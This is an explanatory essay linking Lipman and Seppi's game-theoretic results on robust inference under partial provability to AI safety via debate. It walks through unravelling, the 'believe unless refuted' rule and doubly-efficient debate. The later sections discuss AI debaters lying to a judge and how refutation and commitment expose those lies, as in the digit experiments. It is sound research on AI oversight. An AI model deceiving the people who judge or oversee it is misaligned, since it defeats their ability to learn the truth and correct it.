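# Lipman and Seppi on Robust Inference with Partial Provability, and Its Parallel with AI Debate

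## What problem did Lipman and Seppi set out to solve?

People often have to make decisions by relying on others who know more than they do and who want the decision to go a certain way. Information economists study how much of the truth can come out in such situations. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) showed that a decision maker who knows almost nothing about the speakers' motives can still learn the whole truth, as long as the speakers want different decisions and can prove a little of what they say. AI safety researchers have since proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other, in the hope that each will expose the other's falsehoods. Lipman and Seppi's model offers one way to study when that hope is reasonable.

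Suppose a judge must set damages. The claimant and the defendant both know exactly how large the loss was, but the judge does not. Whatever the true loss, the claimant wants a high figure and the defendant a low one, so neither has any inherent reason to be honest. In the survey essay *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) explains the model with a similar case. The true loss is the *state*, meaning the complete fact of the matter. The two parties are the *debaters*, who know the state and care about what the judge concludes. The judge is the *observer*, who listens and then decides.

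What the observer can learn depends on what the debaters can say in each state. Lipman writes M<sub>i</sub>(s) for the set of messages that debater i can send in state s. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is available in every state. For example, the claimant can say "I lost a million dollars" whether she lost a million or nothing. A message available in only some states is *evidence*. A house deed with someone's name on it proves that this person owns or has owned a home, because the deed wouldn't exist otherwise. (If forgery is possible, Lipman notes, the deed proves only the weaker claim that the person has owned a home or someone has committed forgery.) A message available in exactly one state proves that state outright, but most real evidence proves less. *Partial provability* means that debaters can prove some true claims but not necessarily the whole truth.

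This judge learns nothing from one biased speaker's cheap talk. If she believed whatever number the claimant gave, the claimant would always give the highest one.

### What one speaker with full proof reveals

If the claimant has evidence, however, a single biased speaker can be enough for the judge to learn the truth. Suppose there is no defendant, and the claimant lost 100, 200 or 300 thousand dollars, each equally likely as far as the judge can tell. The claimant can prove the exact loss with receipts, which she cannot forge, or keep quiet. Suppose the judge responds to silence by awarding the average, 200. Then a claimant who lost 300 does better to show her receipts, so silence can only come from someone who lost 100 or 200, and the average falls to 150. Now a claimant who lost 200 also does better to show her receipts. Silence can then only come from a claimant who lost 100, so the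 judge can safely respond to it by awarding 100. The judge therefore learns the true loss in all three cases.

Economists call this argument unravelling, and two 1981 papers established it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman uses the example of a seller of boxes of apples. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, it must hold exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer treats anything withheld as bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

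The argument requires two strong assumptions, that lying is impossible and that the speaker can prove the exact truth in every state. Grossman describes the second as the essence of the matter: a high-quality seller can always disclose fully, so only a low-quality seller would choose not to. Milgrom acknowledges that verifiability in his model "takes an extreme form", because the buyer can in effect check even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. He also considers a version in which the buyer can take in only a fixed number of observations, fewer than the salesman has, and the salesman reports his most favourable ones. The buyer can then infer that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported, but not what they are.

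The observer also has to know what the speaker wants in order to know which way to be skeptical. The judge can infer from silence that the loss is small only because she knows that the claimant wants a large award. If the claimant might prefer to have the loss look small, she could be staying silent to hide a large one.

### What a rival adds

Courts hear from more than one party, and a long tradition in law and politics holds that rival advocates reveal information that a single one would hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined this belief for parties with verifiable information in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, published in the *Rand Journal of Economics* in 1986. A decision maker who reasons strategically, and who knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, may not need competition, which is the unravelling case again. A naive or poorly informed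 decision maker may still go wrong even with competing advocates. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can make up for much of the knowledge and sophistication she lacks.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the mechanism in *Competition in Persuasion*, full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some party wants that state known. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The party that wants the state known proves it, so the observer doesn't have to work out what anyone's silence means.

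Rivalry alone does not guarantee this, because the outcome depends heavily on what each rival can show and about whom. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which rivalry leads two drug companies to withhold information. Each chooses whether to reveal how well its own drug works. If both reveal, each sells to 34% of consumers; if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that reveals alone gets 20% while its silent rival gets 40%, so both stay silent. This happens because each can disclose facts only about its own drug. If each could also disclose the facts about the other's drug, it would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

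In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties can verify what they disclose. A defendant who wants the judge to know that the loss was 400 has to be able to prove that figure. In most disputes he can't, though he can show that a particular invoice is false or that a machine on the claimant's list still works.

### How little is enough?

Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, a Queen's University working paper from April 1992, considered speakers whose payoffs depend on the decision and not directly on what they know. Their examples were advertising, lobbying, trials, political debates and contests for control of a company. They found that full revelation is possible in equilibrium even with very limited provability and surprisingly weak assumptions about what the parties want. They also studied the effects of the number of parties, how the parties' preferences relate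 to each other, and whether they speak at the same time or in turn.

In their August 1995 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Lipman and Seppi look for a stronger result than the possibility of full revelation in equilibrium, which helps an observer little if she cannot tell which equilibrium the debaters are playing or what game they think they are in. They study the observer's *inference rule*, her fixed way of drawing a conclusion from what she has heard and seen. The rule is *robust* if it leads to the truth even when she knows very little about the debaters' preferences or strategies. Lipman and Seppi give necessary and sufficient conditions for such rules to exist. They find that she needs "surprisingly little provability" when all she knows is that the debaters have *conflicting preferences*, meaning that for any two conclusions she might reach, some debater prefers the first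 and some debater prefers the second. Whenever she is about to make a mistake, then, some debater would prefer that she reach the right conclusion, but that debater also needs the means to correct her.

*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) lists the 1995 article among many that stop unravelling by adding some feature to the original disclosure model. In the 1995 article, that feature is the shortage of proof. An example from Lipman's essay, which slightly modifies the original model, is the easiest way to see what replaces unravelling.

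### A thousand possible losses

Suppose the loss is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the judge wants to award exactly that amount. The claimant, debater 1, always wants a higher award. She has no evidence, so she can claim any number, whatever the true loss. The defendant, debater 2, always wants a lower award. He cannot prove what the loss was, but each of his messages can rule out any one number except the true loss. If the loss was 400, for example, he can prove that it was not 700. There is time for only two messages in total, and the judge decides who sends them.

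Hearing both messages from the defendant works badly, even though he has all the evidence and the claimant has only her word and a motive to exaggerate. The defendant will rule out 1,000 and 999, the two numbers he fears most. If he fails to rule out 1,000, the judge can conclude that the loss was 1,000, and if he rules out 1,000 but not 999, she can conclude that it was 999. The unravelling stops after these two steps. In each of the other 998 states he sends the same two messages, so a defendant who caused a loss of 3 cannot distinguish himself from one who caused a loss of 990.

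However the judge interprets the defendant's messages, some pair of them gets him the lowest award he can get, and he can send that pair in every state except the two it rules out. She therefore makes the same award in at least 998 of the 1,000 states. By the same reasoning, even if the defendant could send 500 messages, she would make the same award in at least 500 states.

Now suppose the claimant speaks first and the defendant replies. The judge treats the claimant's number as a claim about the true loss. She awards that number unless the defendant's message rules it out, in which case she awards the lowest number still possible, which is the worst outcome for the claimant.

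Suppose the true loss was 400. If the claimant says 400, the defendant can't disprove it, because no evidence against 400 exists. She gets 400, whatever other amounts he rules out.

If she exaggerates and says 700, the defendant can prove that the loss was not 700. He does so because it lowers the award from 700 to 1, and the claimant gets 1 instead of the 400 she would have received by telling the truth. The same happens if she says 401 or 1,000, since the defendant can refute every false number.

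Understating the loss does not help her either. If she claims 250, the defendant again prefers to refute the claim, because he would then pay 1 instead of 250. Even if he let it stand, she would get 250, which is less than 400. If she claims 1, he lets the claim stand and she gets 1, because refuting it would make 2 the lowest number remaining.

The same argument works for every true loss above 1. If the loss is exactly 1, lying can't reduce the claimant's award, but the award is still correct because the defendant refutes the lie and the judge awards 1. So the judge makes the right award in all 1,000 states after hearing one unsupported assertion and one small piece of evidence.

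Surprisingly, the claimant's message, which has no proof behind it, is more useful than hundreds of messages with proof. The defendant has plenty of evidence, but each item proves very little, and left to himself he presents whichever items suit him. The claimant's number identifies the one item that matters. If he has that item, he will present it, and if he doesn't present it, the judge knows he doesn't have it. The order of speaking matters for the same reason. If the defendant spoke first, nobody could check the claimant's claim afterwards, so she would say whatever raised the award most, and the judge would make the same award in at least 999 states.

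The judge does need to know one fact about motives here, which is the award the claimant would like least, so that she can punish a refuted claim. Lipman mentions a variant in which the defendant, having refuted the claim, names the replacement number himself. Because the two parties want opposite things, he will name the one that hurts the claimant most. The judge then needs to know only that their interests are opposed, not which of them wants the higher award. The general rule in the 1995 article, which Lipman and Seppi call "believe unless refuted", extends this idea to many debaters and to other kinds of evidence.

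### The parallel proposal in AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a training method with similar participants. They were concerned that some tasks are too complicated for people to train an AI system by judging its behaviour. In *AI debate*, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, a system can answer the question without a debate. The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

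## How does "believe unless refuted" lead to the truth?

The judge's rule in the thousand-loss example suited one particular claimant and defendant. Lipman then gives a general version for any number of debaters, again in a slightly modified form of the 1995 model.

### Who can say what

There is a finite set S of possible states. Lipman assumes for simplicity that all the debaters have the same evidence in any given state s, so a single set M(s) describes what each can show. An item of evidence *refutes* a state if it would not be available in that state. Debaters can only present evidence that is available in the true state, so nobody can refute the true state.

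The debaters speak in sequence. Each message consists of a claim, which names a state and is cheap talk, and one item of evidence. The order of speaking can be fixed or depend on what the debaters say. For example, debater 1's statement might determine whether debater 2 or debater 3 speaks next. But every debater must get at least one turn, whatever the others say.

The debaters' preferences do not depend on the state, and the observer knows only that they conflict, meaning that for any two conclusions, some debater prefers the first and another prefers the second. If there are just two debaters, they must rank all the conclusions in opposite orders. With more debaters, the condition is easier to meet. Suppose three departments compete for a grant that should go to whichever would use it best, and each cares only about whether it wins. No two departments have exactly opposite preferences,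 but for any two possible winners, each would rather win than have the other win.

### The rule

The observer applies the "believe unless refuted" rule, or BUR, as follows.

1. The first debater claims a state and presents an item of evidence. If the evidence meets the burden of proof for that state, the observer accepts the claim for the time being.
2. The accepted claim stands until some debater presents evidence that refutes it. The observer then accepts that debater's own claim instead, if his evidence meets the burden of proof for it.
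3. When the debate ends, the observer concludes that the claim still standing is true.

If a debater names a state without meeting its burden of proof, the observer treats him as having claimed a different state, one that fits all the evidence so far and whose burden of proof he has met. Lipman notes that such a state always exists under his own assumptions. If there are several, the observer can choose among them in any way, provided the debaters know how she will choose.

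### Why some claims need proof

*Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) repeats an example from the 1995 article that shows why the observer can't just believe every claim that no one has refuted. A person who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece, but a person who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises.

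Suppose the observer accepts without proof that someone can play. If that is false, nobody can refute it, because no evidence can show that a person is unable to play. If she instead accepts without proof that the person can't play, and that is false, a performance will refute it. So she should demand proof only from whoever says that the person can play.

In general, if M(t) is a strict subset of M(s), nothing available in state t can refute a claim of s, so a debater who claims s must rule out t himself. The burden of proof B(s) is the set of items in M(s) that belong to no such M(t). To claim s, a debater must present an item from B(s). If no state's evidence set is a strict subset of M(s), B(s) is the whole of M(s) and any item in it will do.

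The burden of proof blocks the false claims that nobody could refute. To refute the other false claims, the debaters need suitable evidence, and *refutability* is the condition that they have it. For any two different states s and t, it requires B(s) to contain at least one item that is not in M(t), unless M(s) is a strict subset of M(t).

Suppose the true state is s and the observer has accepted a false claim t. The condition gives every debater a single item that both refutes t and meets the burden of proof for s. A single item has to do both because a debater may have only one turn.

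### The theorem and its proof

Lipman shows that if refutability holds and the observer uses the BUR rule, every equilibrium among the debaters leads her to the true state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the true state is s, but in some equilibrium the observer concludes t. Because preferences conflict, some debater would rather she concluded s. Call him the objector. He gets a turn at some point, and the next step is to work out what he could do with it.

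Suppose first that a claim u is standing when his turn comes. This claim might be t, or it might be one that someone overturns later. But u can't be s, because nobody could have refuted s, so the observer would have ended up with the truth.

M(s) also cannot be a strict subset of M(u). The observer accepts u only if the evidence has already ruled out every state whose evidence set is a strict subset of M(u). Since s is the true state, no evidence can rule it out, so s is not one of those states.

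Refutability therefore applies, and B(s) contains an item that is not in M(u). The objector can present this item and claim s. The item refutes u and meets the burden of proof for s, so the observer accepts s. Nobody can refute s later, so she ends up concluding s.

If the objector speaks first, there is no standing claim to refute. He can claim s with an item from B(s), and again nobody can overturn it.

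Either way, the objector could have got a conclusion he prefers by changing only his own strategy. This contradicts the starting assumption that the debaters were in equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist, because the game is finite and the debaters take turns and see all earlier moves.

The objector's correction works whatever the later speakers do, so the observer needs to know little about their strategies. She also doesn't need to know who the objector is. Under the theorem, a debater may still make a false claim in equilibrium, as long as someone else corrects it.

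### Five levels of profit

In one of Lipman's examples, debaters can show that they earned certain profits but can't prove that they aren't hiding others. Suppose two business partners are separating, and a court must decide last year's profit, on a scale from 1 to 5, to set the price at which one buys the other out. The buyer wants a low figure and the seller a high one. Both have the same records, and either can use them to prove that the profit was at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to its true level.

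Suppose the true level is 3. Then M(3) consists of three items: proof that the level is at least 1, proof that it is at least 2, and proof that it is at least 3. Only the first two exist at level 2, so M(2) is a strict subset of M(3), and M(3) is likewise a strict subset of M(4). The burden of proof B(3) contains only the proof that the level is at least 3, since the other two items are also available at lower levels.

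Suppose the buyer speaks first. He claims that the profit was 1 and proves that it was at least 1. This meets the burden of proof for that level, so the court accepts his claim for now. The seller then claims that the profit was 3 and proves that it was at least 3. Her proof could not exist if the profit had been 1, so it refutes the buyer's claim. It also meets the burden of proof for level 3, so the court concludes that the profit was 3.

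The seller would prefer the court to say 5. But the burden of proof for 5 is proof of at least 5, and she has none. If she claims 5 and shows proof of at least 3, the court treats this as a claim of 3. Without the burden of proof, the court would believe her claim of 5, because the buyer cannot show that the profit was less than 5. Any evidence he can present when the profit is 3 would also exist if it were 5.

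If the seller speaks first, she claims 3 with proof of at least 3, and nothing the buyer can present will lower the figure. The same reasoning works for every true level. Proof of the true level can refute a claim that is too low, and a claim that is too high can't meet its burden of proof.

In this case the seller's proof alone leads the court to the right figure, and she would show the same proof if the buyer were absent. The court still needs to hear from both partners because it doesn't know which of them wants the high figure. If it heard from only one, and that partner wanted the profit to look small, he would show proof that it is at least 1, and the court would wrongly conclude that it is 1.

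### Ten inspections

In another of Lipman's examples, a state is a list of N signals and the debaters can show any k of them. Suppose a factory has passed or failed each of ten inspections, so there are 1,024 possible lists of results. The factory's owner and a critic both know all ten results and have the documents, but each has time to show an official only one result.

Any two different lists disagree about at least one inspection, so each provides an item of evidence that the other lacks. No evidence set is therefore a strict subset of another, and any single result meets the burden of proof for the true list. If a false list is standing, a debater can show a result on which it differs from the true list. That one result refutes the false list and also supports the true one, so refutability holds. The argument is the same for any N and for any k of at least 1, because a debater can always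 include a signal on which the two lists differ. (It would also hold in the thousand-loss example if both parties could rule out any one false figure.)

A single result proves little, since it leaves 512 of the 1,024 lists possible. The last speaker may also seem free to lie. Suppose the factory failed only inspection 7, and the owner, speaking first, claims that it passed all ten. The critic can show the result of inspection 7 and then claim that the factory failed every inspection. Nobody speaks after the critic, so the official believes this claim.

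But the owner can foresee this. If he admits at the start that the factory failed inspection 7 and passed the rest, the critic can't refute him, so the official concludes that it failed one inspection rather than ten. The last speaker can replace only a false claim, though he may replace it with another false one.

### How much must the evidence differ?

Lipman's theorem gives only a sufficient condition for robust inference, whereas Lipman and Seppi also give necessary ones. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove a simple necessary condition that applies to every procedure. Suppose each debater has the same evidence and preferences in one state as in another. Then the debaters face the same game in both states, with the same equilibria, so no procedure can reliably lead to different conclusions in the two states.

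Refutability rules out such pairs of states. If M(s) and M(t) are identical, neither is a strict subset of the other, but nothing in M(s) can refute t.

Refutability can fail even when every state has different evidence. Suppose a person owns a house, a car or both, and the only evidence is the deed to the house and the registration of the car. The evidence is different in all three states, but a debater who can show only one document can't meet the burden of proof for "both", because the deed would also exist if the person owned only the house, and the registration would also exist if she owned only the car.

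The difficulty disappears if he can show both documents at once. Lipman and Seppi's 1995 article calls this condition "full reports", meaning that a debater can present all his evidence in a single message. Ben-Porath and Lipman credit Lipman and Seppi with identifying it first. Under full reports, refutability holds whenever no two states have the same evidence. The complete evidence from state s is available in state t only if everything in M(s) is also in M(t). So a full report from s meets the burden of proof for s and refutes every false claim that the burden of proof has not already blocked.

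### When only one side has the evidence

Ben-Porath and Lipman describe their paper as closest to the 1995 article, and they point out three limits of the earlier analysis. It assumes that all the debaters have the same evidence and that their preferences conflict, and it mostly considers procedures in which the debaters speak in sequence and only once each. Ben-Porath and Lipman ask what the designer of a procedure can achieve without these restrictions. In each state, the designer wants every equilibrium to produce a particular outcome.

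The assumption of shared evidence is important. Suppose a pianist says that an injury has left him unable to play, and he asks a court to order an insurer to compensate him. If he can still play, only he can prove it, and he would rather not. The insurer wants the court to know the truth but has no evidence. The two sides have conflicting preferences, and the available evidence depends on whether he can play. Yet Ben-Porath and Lipman show, for an example with this structure, that without fines or payments between the parties, no procedure can guarantee the right outcome in both states, because a pianist who can play can always behave exactly as an injured one would.

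The court can't solve the problem by punishing him for not playing, since it would then punish a pianist who really was injured too. But it can solve it with fines that nobody has to pay in equilibrium. Suppose the compensation is worth 100. The procedure that Ben-Porath and Lipman propose would work like this:

- The pianist says whether he can play, and this settles whether he gets the compensation, whatever happens next.
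- The insurer can accept his statement or challenge it. If it accepts, the case ends there.
- If the insurer challenges, the pianist pays a fine of 150, plus 1 more if he does not play. The insurer receives 150 if his performance, or his failure to perform, contradicts his statement. Otherwise the insurer pays 150.

Suppose the pianist can play but says he can't. If the insurer challenges him, he will play, because the compensation no longer depends on whether he plays and playing saves him 1. The insurer foresees this and challenges him, since it will receive 150. The pianist ends up with 100 in compensation and a fine of 150, which is worse than telling the truth and getting nothing.

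If he really can't play and says so, a challenge would cost the insurer 150, so it doesn't make one. He gets the compensation and nobody pays a fine. The court therefore reaches the right outcome in both cases, even though the only person with evidence wanted to hide it.

Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that such procedures exist in general if there are at least two informed parties and the designer can impose large enough fines. The evidence must also satisfy what they call *measurability*, meaning that whenever the designer wants different outcomes in two states, at least one party has different evidence in those states. The parties' preferences need not conflict. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on what anyone would pay to change the outcome, and the parties need to know no more than that about each other.

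These procedures also tolerate some forgery. An injured pianist might be able to fake a performance, but in this procedure faking would save him only 1, so he won't do it if it costs him more than that. The designer can make the saving as small as she likes, so the result holds if forging evidence has any cost, however small.

Large fines may be impractical, so Ben-Porath and Lipman also show that arbitrarily small payments are enough with at least three parties and full reports. All the parties report at once. The procedure is rather artificial, because for some combinations of conflicting reports the outcome goes to whoever named the largest whole number. When the decision is how to divide goods, the designer can often punish a party by giving its share to someone else instead of fining it.

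In all of these procedures, every party knows the state, and the designer commits in advance to how the outcome and any payments depend on what the parties say and show. Ben-Porath and Lipman leave for future work cases where the parties are not fully informed or the designer has less power to commit.

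## How closely does AI debate resemble the model?

Lipman and Seppi's debaters know facts the observer can't see, while AI debaters argue about problems too hard for their judge. But the rules that discourage lying are very similar, and the two fields seem to have worked them out separately.

### The citation record

Irving and colleagues do not cite the 1995 article, and neither do two later papers on the theory of AI debate, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). A search for the article by name finds no work on AI oversight that cites it, though such a search can miss some.

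The lack of a citation doesn't rule out influence, since people sometimes use an idea without citing its source. But Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Their theory comes from computational complexity, as does that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who mention a 1997 model by Feige and Kilian in which two rivals with unlimited computing power try to convince a much weaker verifier. The likeness to Lipman and Seppi's model is probably visible only in hindsight.

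Researchers have begun to apply other economic ideas to AI debate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to study what AI systems with their own objectives would choose to reveal in a debate, and under what assumptions debate would fail. As background, AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites Milgrom's 1981 paper on verifiable disclosure, along with work on cheap talk and persuasion, but not Lipman and Seppi. Their 1995 article is closer to AISI's question than Milgrom's paper, because Milgrom's salesman has no rival. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites Bergemann and colleagues (2026) on how to encourage honesty when the designer doesn't know the agents' preferences or capabilities. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) compare their own economic model with AI debate. They discuss earlier work, including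 Gentzkow and Kamenica on competing persuaders, but not Lipman and Seppi.

### Conflict, evidence and belief

Lipman and Seppi assume that the debaters' preferences conflict. In AI debate, the designer creates that conflict through the zero-sum reward. If one system defends "yes" and the other "no", their preferences over the two conclusions are exactly opposed, as the 1995 model requires when there are two debaters.

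AI debate resembles the model less closely when there are many possible conclusions, because an AI debater wants to win and may not care what else the judge believes. In Kovařík and Carey's model, each debater names a number, and the reward depends on how much closer the judge's final estimate is to one number than to the other. Suppose the debaters name 0.4 and 0.7. Their rewards change if the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.6, but not if it moves from 0.8 to 0.9. If the truth is 0.9 and the judge has settled on 0.8, neither debater has a reason to correct her. The debaters' opening answers have to make up for this, since a debater who can defend 0.9 would do better to name it at the start.

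Collina and colleagues rely on a different kind of conflict. In their example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each with ties to a drug company. Each system's goal combines the patient's wellbeing with a bias toward its own company's drug. When the goals are averaged, the biases may cancel out, leaving the doctor's own goal. Collina and colleagues show that in that case she does as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system, provided she could learn the best treatment from such a system.

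Whenever this doctor is about to choose the worse of two treatments, at least one system prefers the better one, because otherwise the average of the systems' goals could not match hers. That system plays the same role as the objector in Lipman's proof. But the claimant and defendant in the damages case don't satisfy the averaging condition. Neither cares what the true loss was, so no average of their goals matches that of a judge who wants to award the true loss. Lipman and Seppi don't need this kind of shared interest because their debaters have evidence.

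AI debate needs evidence too. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. In a game they designed for people, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters can say anything about the picture, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win, so by not revealing it he admits that she is right. The judge can therefore believe many unsupported statements about colours, as an observer using the "believe unless refuted" rule (BUR) would. Irving and colleagues played this game only informally, and found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the debaters knew how to play.

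Another of their experiments shows why the burden of proof matters. Two programs see a handwritten digit and each names a digit. They then take turns revealing bright pixels to a third program, the judge, which decides between the two answers. The lies that succeed mostly involve 8s and 9s. For example, a 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suggest this is because the debaters can't reveal dark pixels, so an honest debater can't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

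This is like the case of the person who can't prove that he is unable to play the piano. Almost every bright pixel in a 5 could also belong to an 8, so hardly anything can refute a false claim of 8. Under the BUR rule, a debater who claimed 8 would first have to reveal a bright pixel that a 5 would lack.

### The closest match

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study what they call *doubly-efficient debate*. One debater, A, claims that a long calculation gives the answer "yes" and writes out every step. The other, B, names a step that B claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step and accepts A's answer if the step is correct, or rejects the answer otherwise.

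Suppose the question is whether three invoices, for 40, 25 and 60, total more than 130. They total 125, but A wants the judge to answer "yes", so A writes the running totals as 40, 75 and 135. The second step is wrong, because 40 plus 25 is 65, though the third correctly adds 60 to 75. B points to the second step, and the judge can reject A's answer by adding only two numbers, as she could even if there were a million invoices.

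In the general proof, if the right answer is "yes", A can write out the correct calculation, and B has no wrong step to name. If the right answer is "no", any calculation that ends in "yes" contains at least one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and B can find it by doing the calculation himself. So a claim can be refuted exactly when it is false, which is what refutability and the burden of proof achieve in Lipman's version.

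For a calculation of T steps, each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is little more than doing the calculation once would take. The judge's work grows only with log T. This version of the protocol allows *cross-examination*, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. The judge can also look up parts of A's working without reading the rest.

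Some steps can be questions of human judgement. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a supposed flaw in its methods. A has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say three in four. If B objects, human raters look at that one study. A wins if the share who agree is close enough to A's estimate, and otherwise B wins.

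Because people's answers vary, the honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning a single debate of this kind. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance. The guarantee also requires cross-examination. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the calculation gets longer, as long as small changes in people's answers can't change the final result much.

After training, the two systems still debate, but no person judges them. Users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw, which is almost the BUR rule. Unlike an objector under that rule, B doesn't need to offer a replacement claim, because the question has only two possible answers and refuting "yes" leaves "no".

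Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than Lipman's in one way. Lipman's theorem applies when all the debaters play equilibrium strategies. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater who is right has a strategy that does well against anything the opponent might do, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

### What free claims add

In doubly-efficient debate, A's written calculation tells B exactly what to attack. Two models without such claims show how much this helps.

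Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), whose model Lipman describes, consider a dispute over five issues. Each issue favours either the claimant or the defendant, so there are 32 possible states, and the judge wants to rule for whichever side is favoured by more issues. The claimant shows one issue that favours her, and the defendant may answer with one that favours him. Neither can say anything about the other issues.

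Glazer and Rubinstein show that the judge's best rule still gives the wrong result in three of the 32 states. The following rule does this well:

| If the claimant shows issue | the defendant wins by showing issue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If only issues 1 and 2 favour the claimant, she should lose, but she wins by showing issue 1 because the defendant can't answer with issue 2. The same error occurs when only issues 3 and 4 favour her. The third error occurs when issues 1, 3 and 5 favour her. She should win, but the defendant can use issue 2 or 4 to answer whichever of the three she shows.

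The rule works as well as it does because each issue the claimant shows is also a coded claim about others. When she shows issue 2, for instance, she in effect claims issues 2, 3 and 5. But there are ten possible sets of three issues and only five issues to show, so the code can't distinguish all the sets.

If the claimant can also talk, the errors disappear. She names three issues that she says favour her, and the defendant wins if he can show that any one of them favours him. If she has a majority, she can name three that do favour her, and he can't show otherwise. If she doesn't, at least one of any three she names must favour him.

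The same gap appears in Kovařík and Carey's *feature debate*. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters state their answers and then take turns revealing features, N each. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on the features she sees, but she ignores that the debaters chose them and draws no conclusion from what they leave out.

Under these rules, N rounds are enough for any question that depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all alone. With N + 1 features, the debate can fail. Suppose each feature can be any number from 0 to 1, and the question is whether N + 1 particular features all equal exactly 1. The judge considers this so unlikely that she answers "no" until she has seen all of them. If the true answer is "yes", an honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent uses his turns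 on irrelevant features. The judge then answers "no", which is the largest possible error. If the question is instead whether an odd number of N + 1 yes-or-no features are "yes", the judge thinks the chances are even until she sees the last one.

A debater who could claim the values of all the relevant features would need only one round. If the claim were false, the opponent could refute it by revealing one feature, just as a single result refutes any false list in Lipman's example of the ten inspections. This works only if the judge accepts the claim when the opponent doesn't refute it, but the judge in feature debate learns nothing from an opponent's silence.

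Kovařík and Carey come close to this reasoning. They leave lies about single features out of their model because an opponent could point out the lie, and the judge could then test the feature and penalise the liar. They also say that larger claims, which commit a debater to a consistent story, seem critical to debate's success, and they propose adding them in future work.

Some experimental evidence supports the value of commitment. In the handwritten-digit game, Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any wrong guess. With six pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of the time in this version and 88.9% when the liar had to commit. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. These players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the results indicate what strong play can achieve in a simple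 game but are weak evidence about trained systems arguing in ordinary language.

### Hidden facts and hard calculations

The two theories differ mainly in why the observer can't find the truth without help. Lipman and Seppi limit what the debaters can prove. Their observer reasons perfectly, but she can't work out how large a loss was without seeing the records. Irving and colleagues instead limit what the judge can compute. A beginner looking at a Go board has all the information needed to find the best move but can't work it out, though she could do so without the debaters if she had unlimited time to think.

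This difference is easy to miss in the pixel games, which are closer to the 1995 model than to the proposal they were meant to test. In 2018 it was hard to find AI systems that were better than people at the relevant tasks, so Irving and colleagues replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", as they put it, by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. By herself, the judge can answer questions that take *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If an AI system proposes a solution, she can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. If a second system can reply, she can answer questions about whether the first system has a statement that no reply can refute.

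Each extra turn extends the range further. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof relies on a known theorem that any such question can be put in the form "Is there a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, that ends in a successful quick check?" This is equivalent to asking whether the first debater can win. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, since it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors.

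For some of these questions, the correct calculation is far too long to write down. A debater then can't claim a complete state in one message, as Lipman and Seppi's debaters can, and the opponent has no list of steps to search for a mistake. The debaters have to keep dividing the claim until they reach a part small enough to check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven.

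1. Alice has to say how many are in each half. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob challenges the second half.
2. She says that there is one from 9 to 12 and that there are two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second of these claims.
3. She says that there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob again challenges the second claim.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges the claim about 15, and the judge checks that 15 is 3 times 5.

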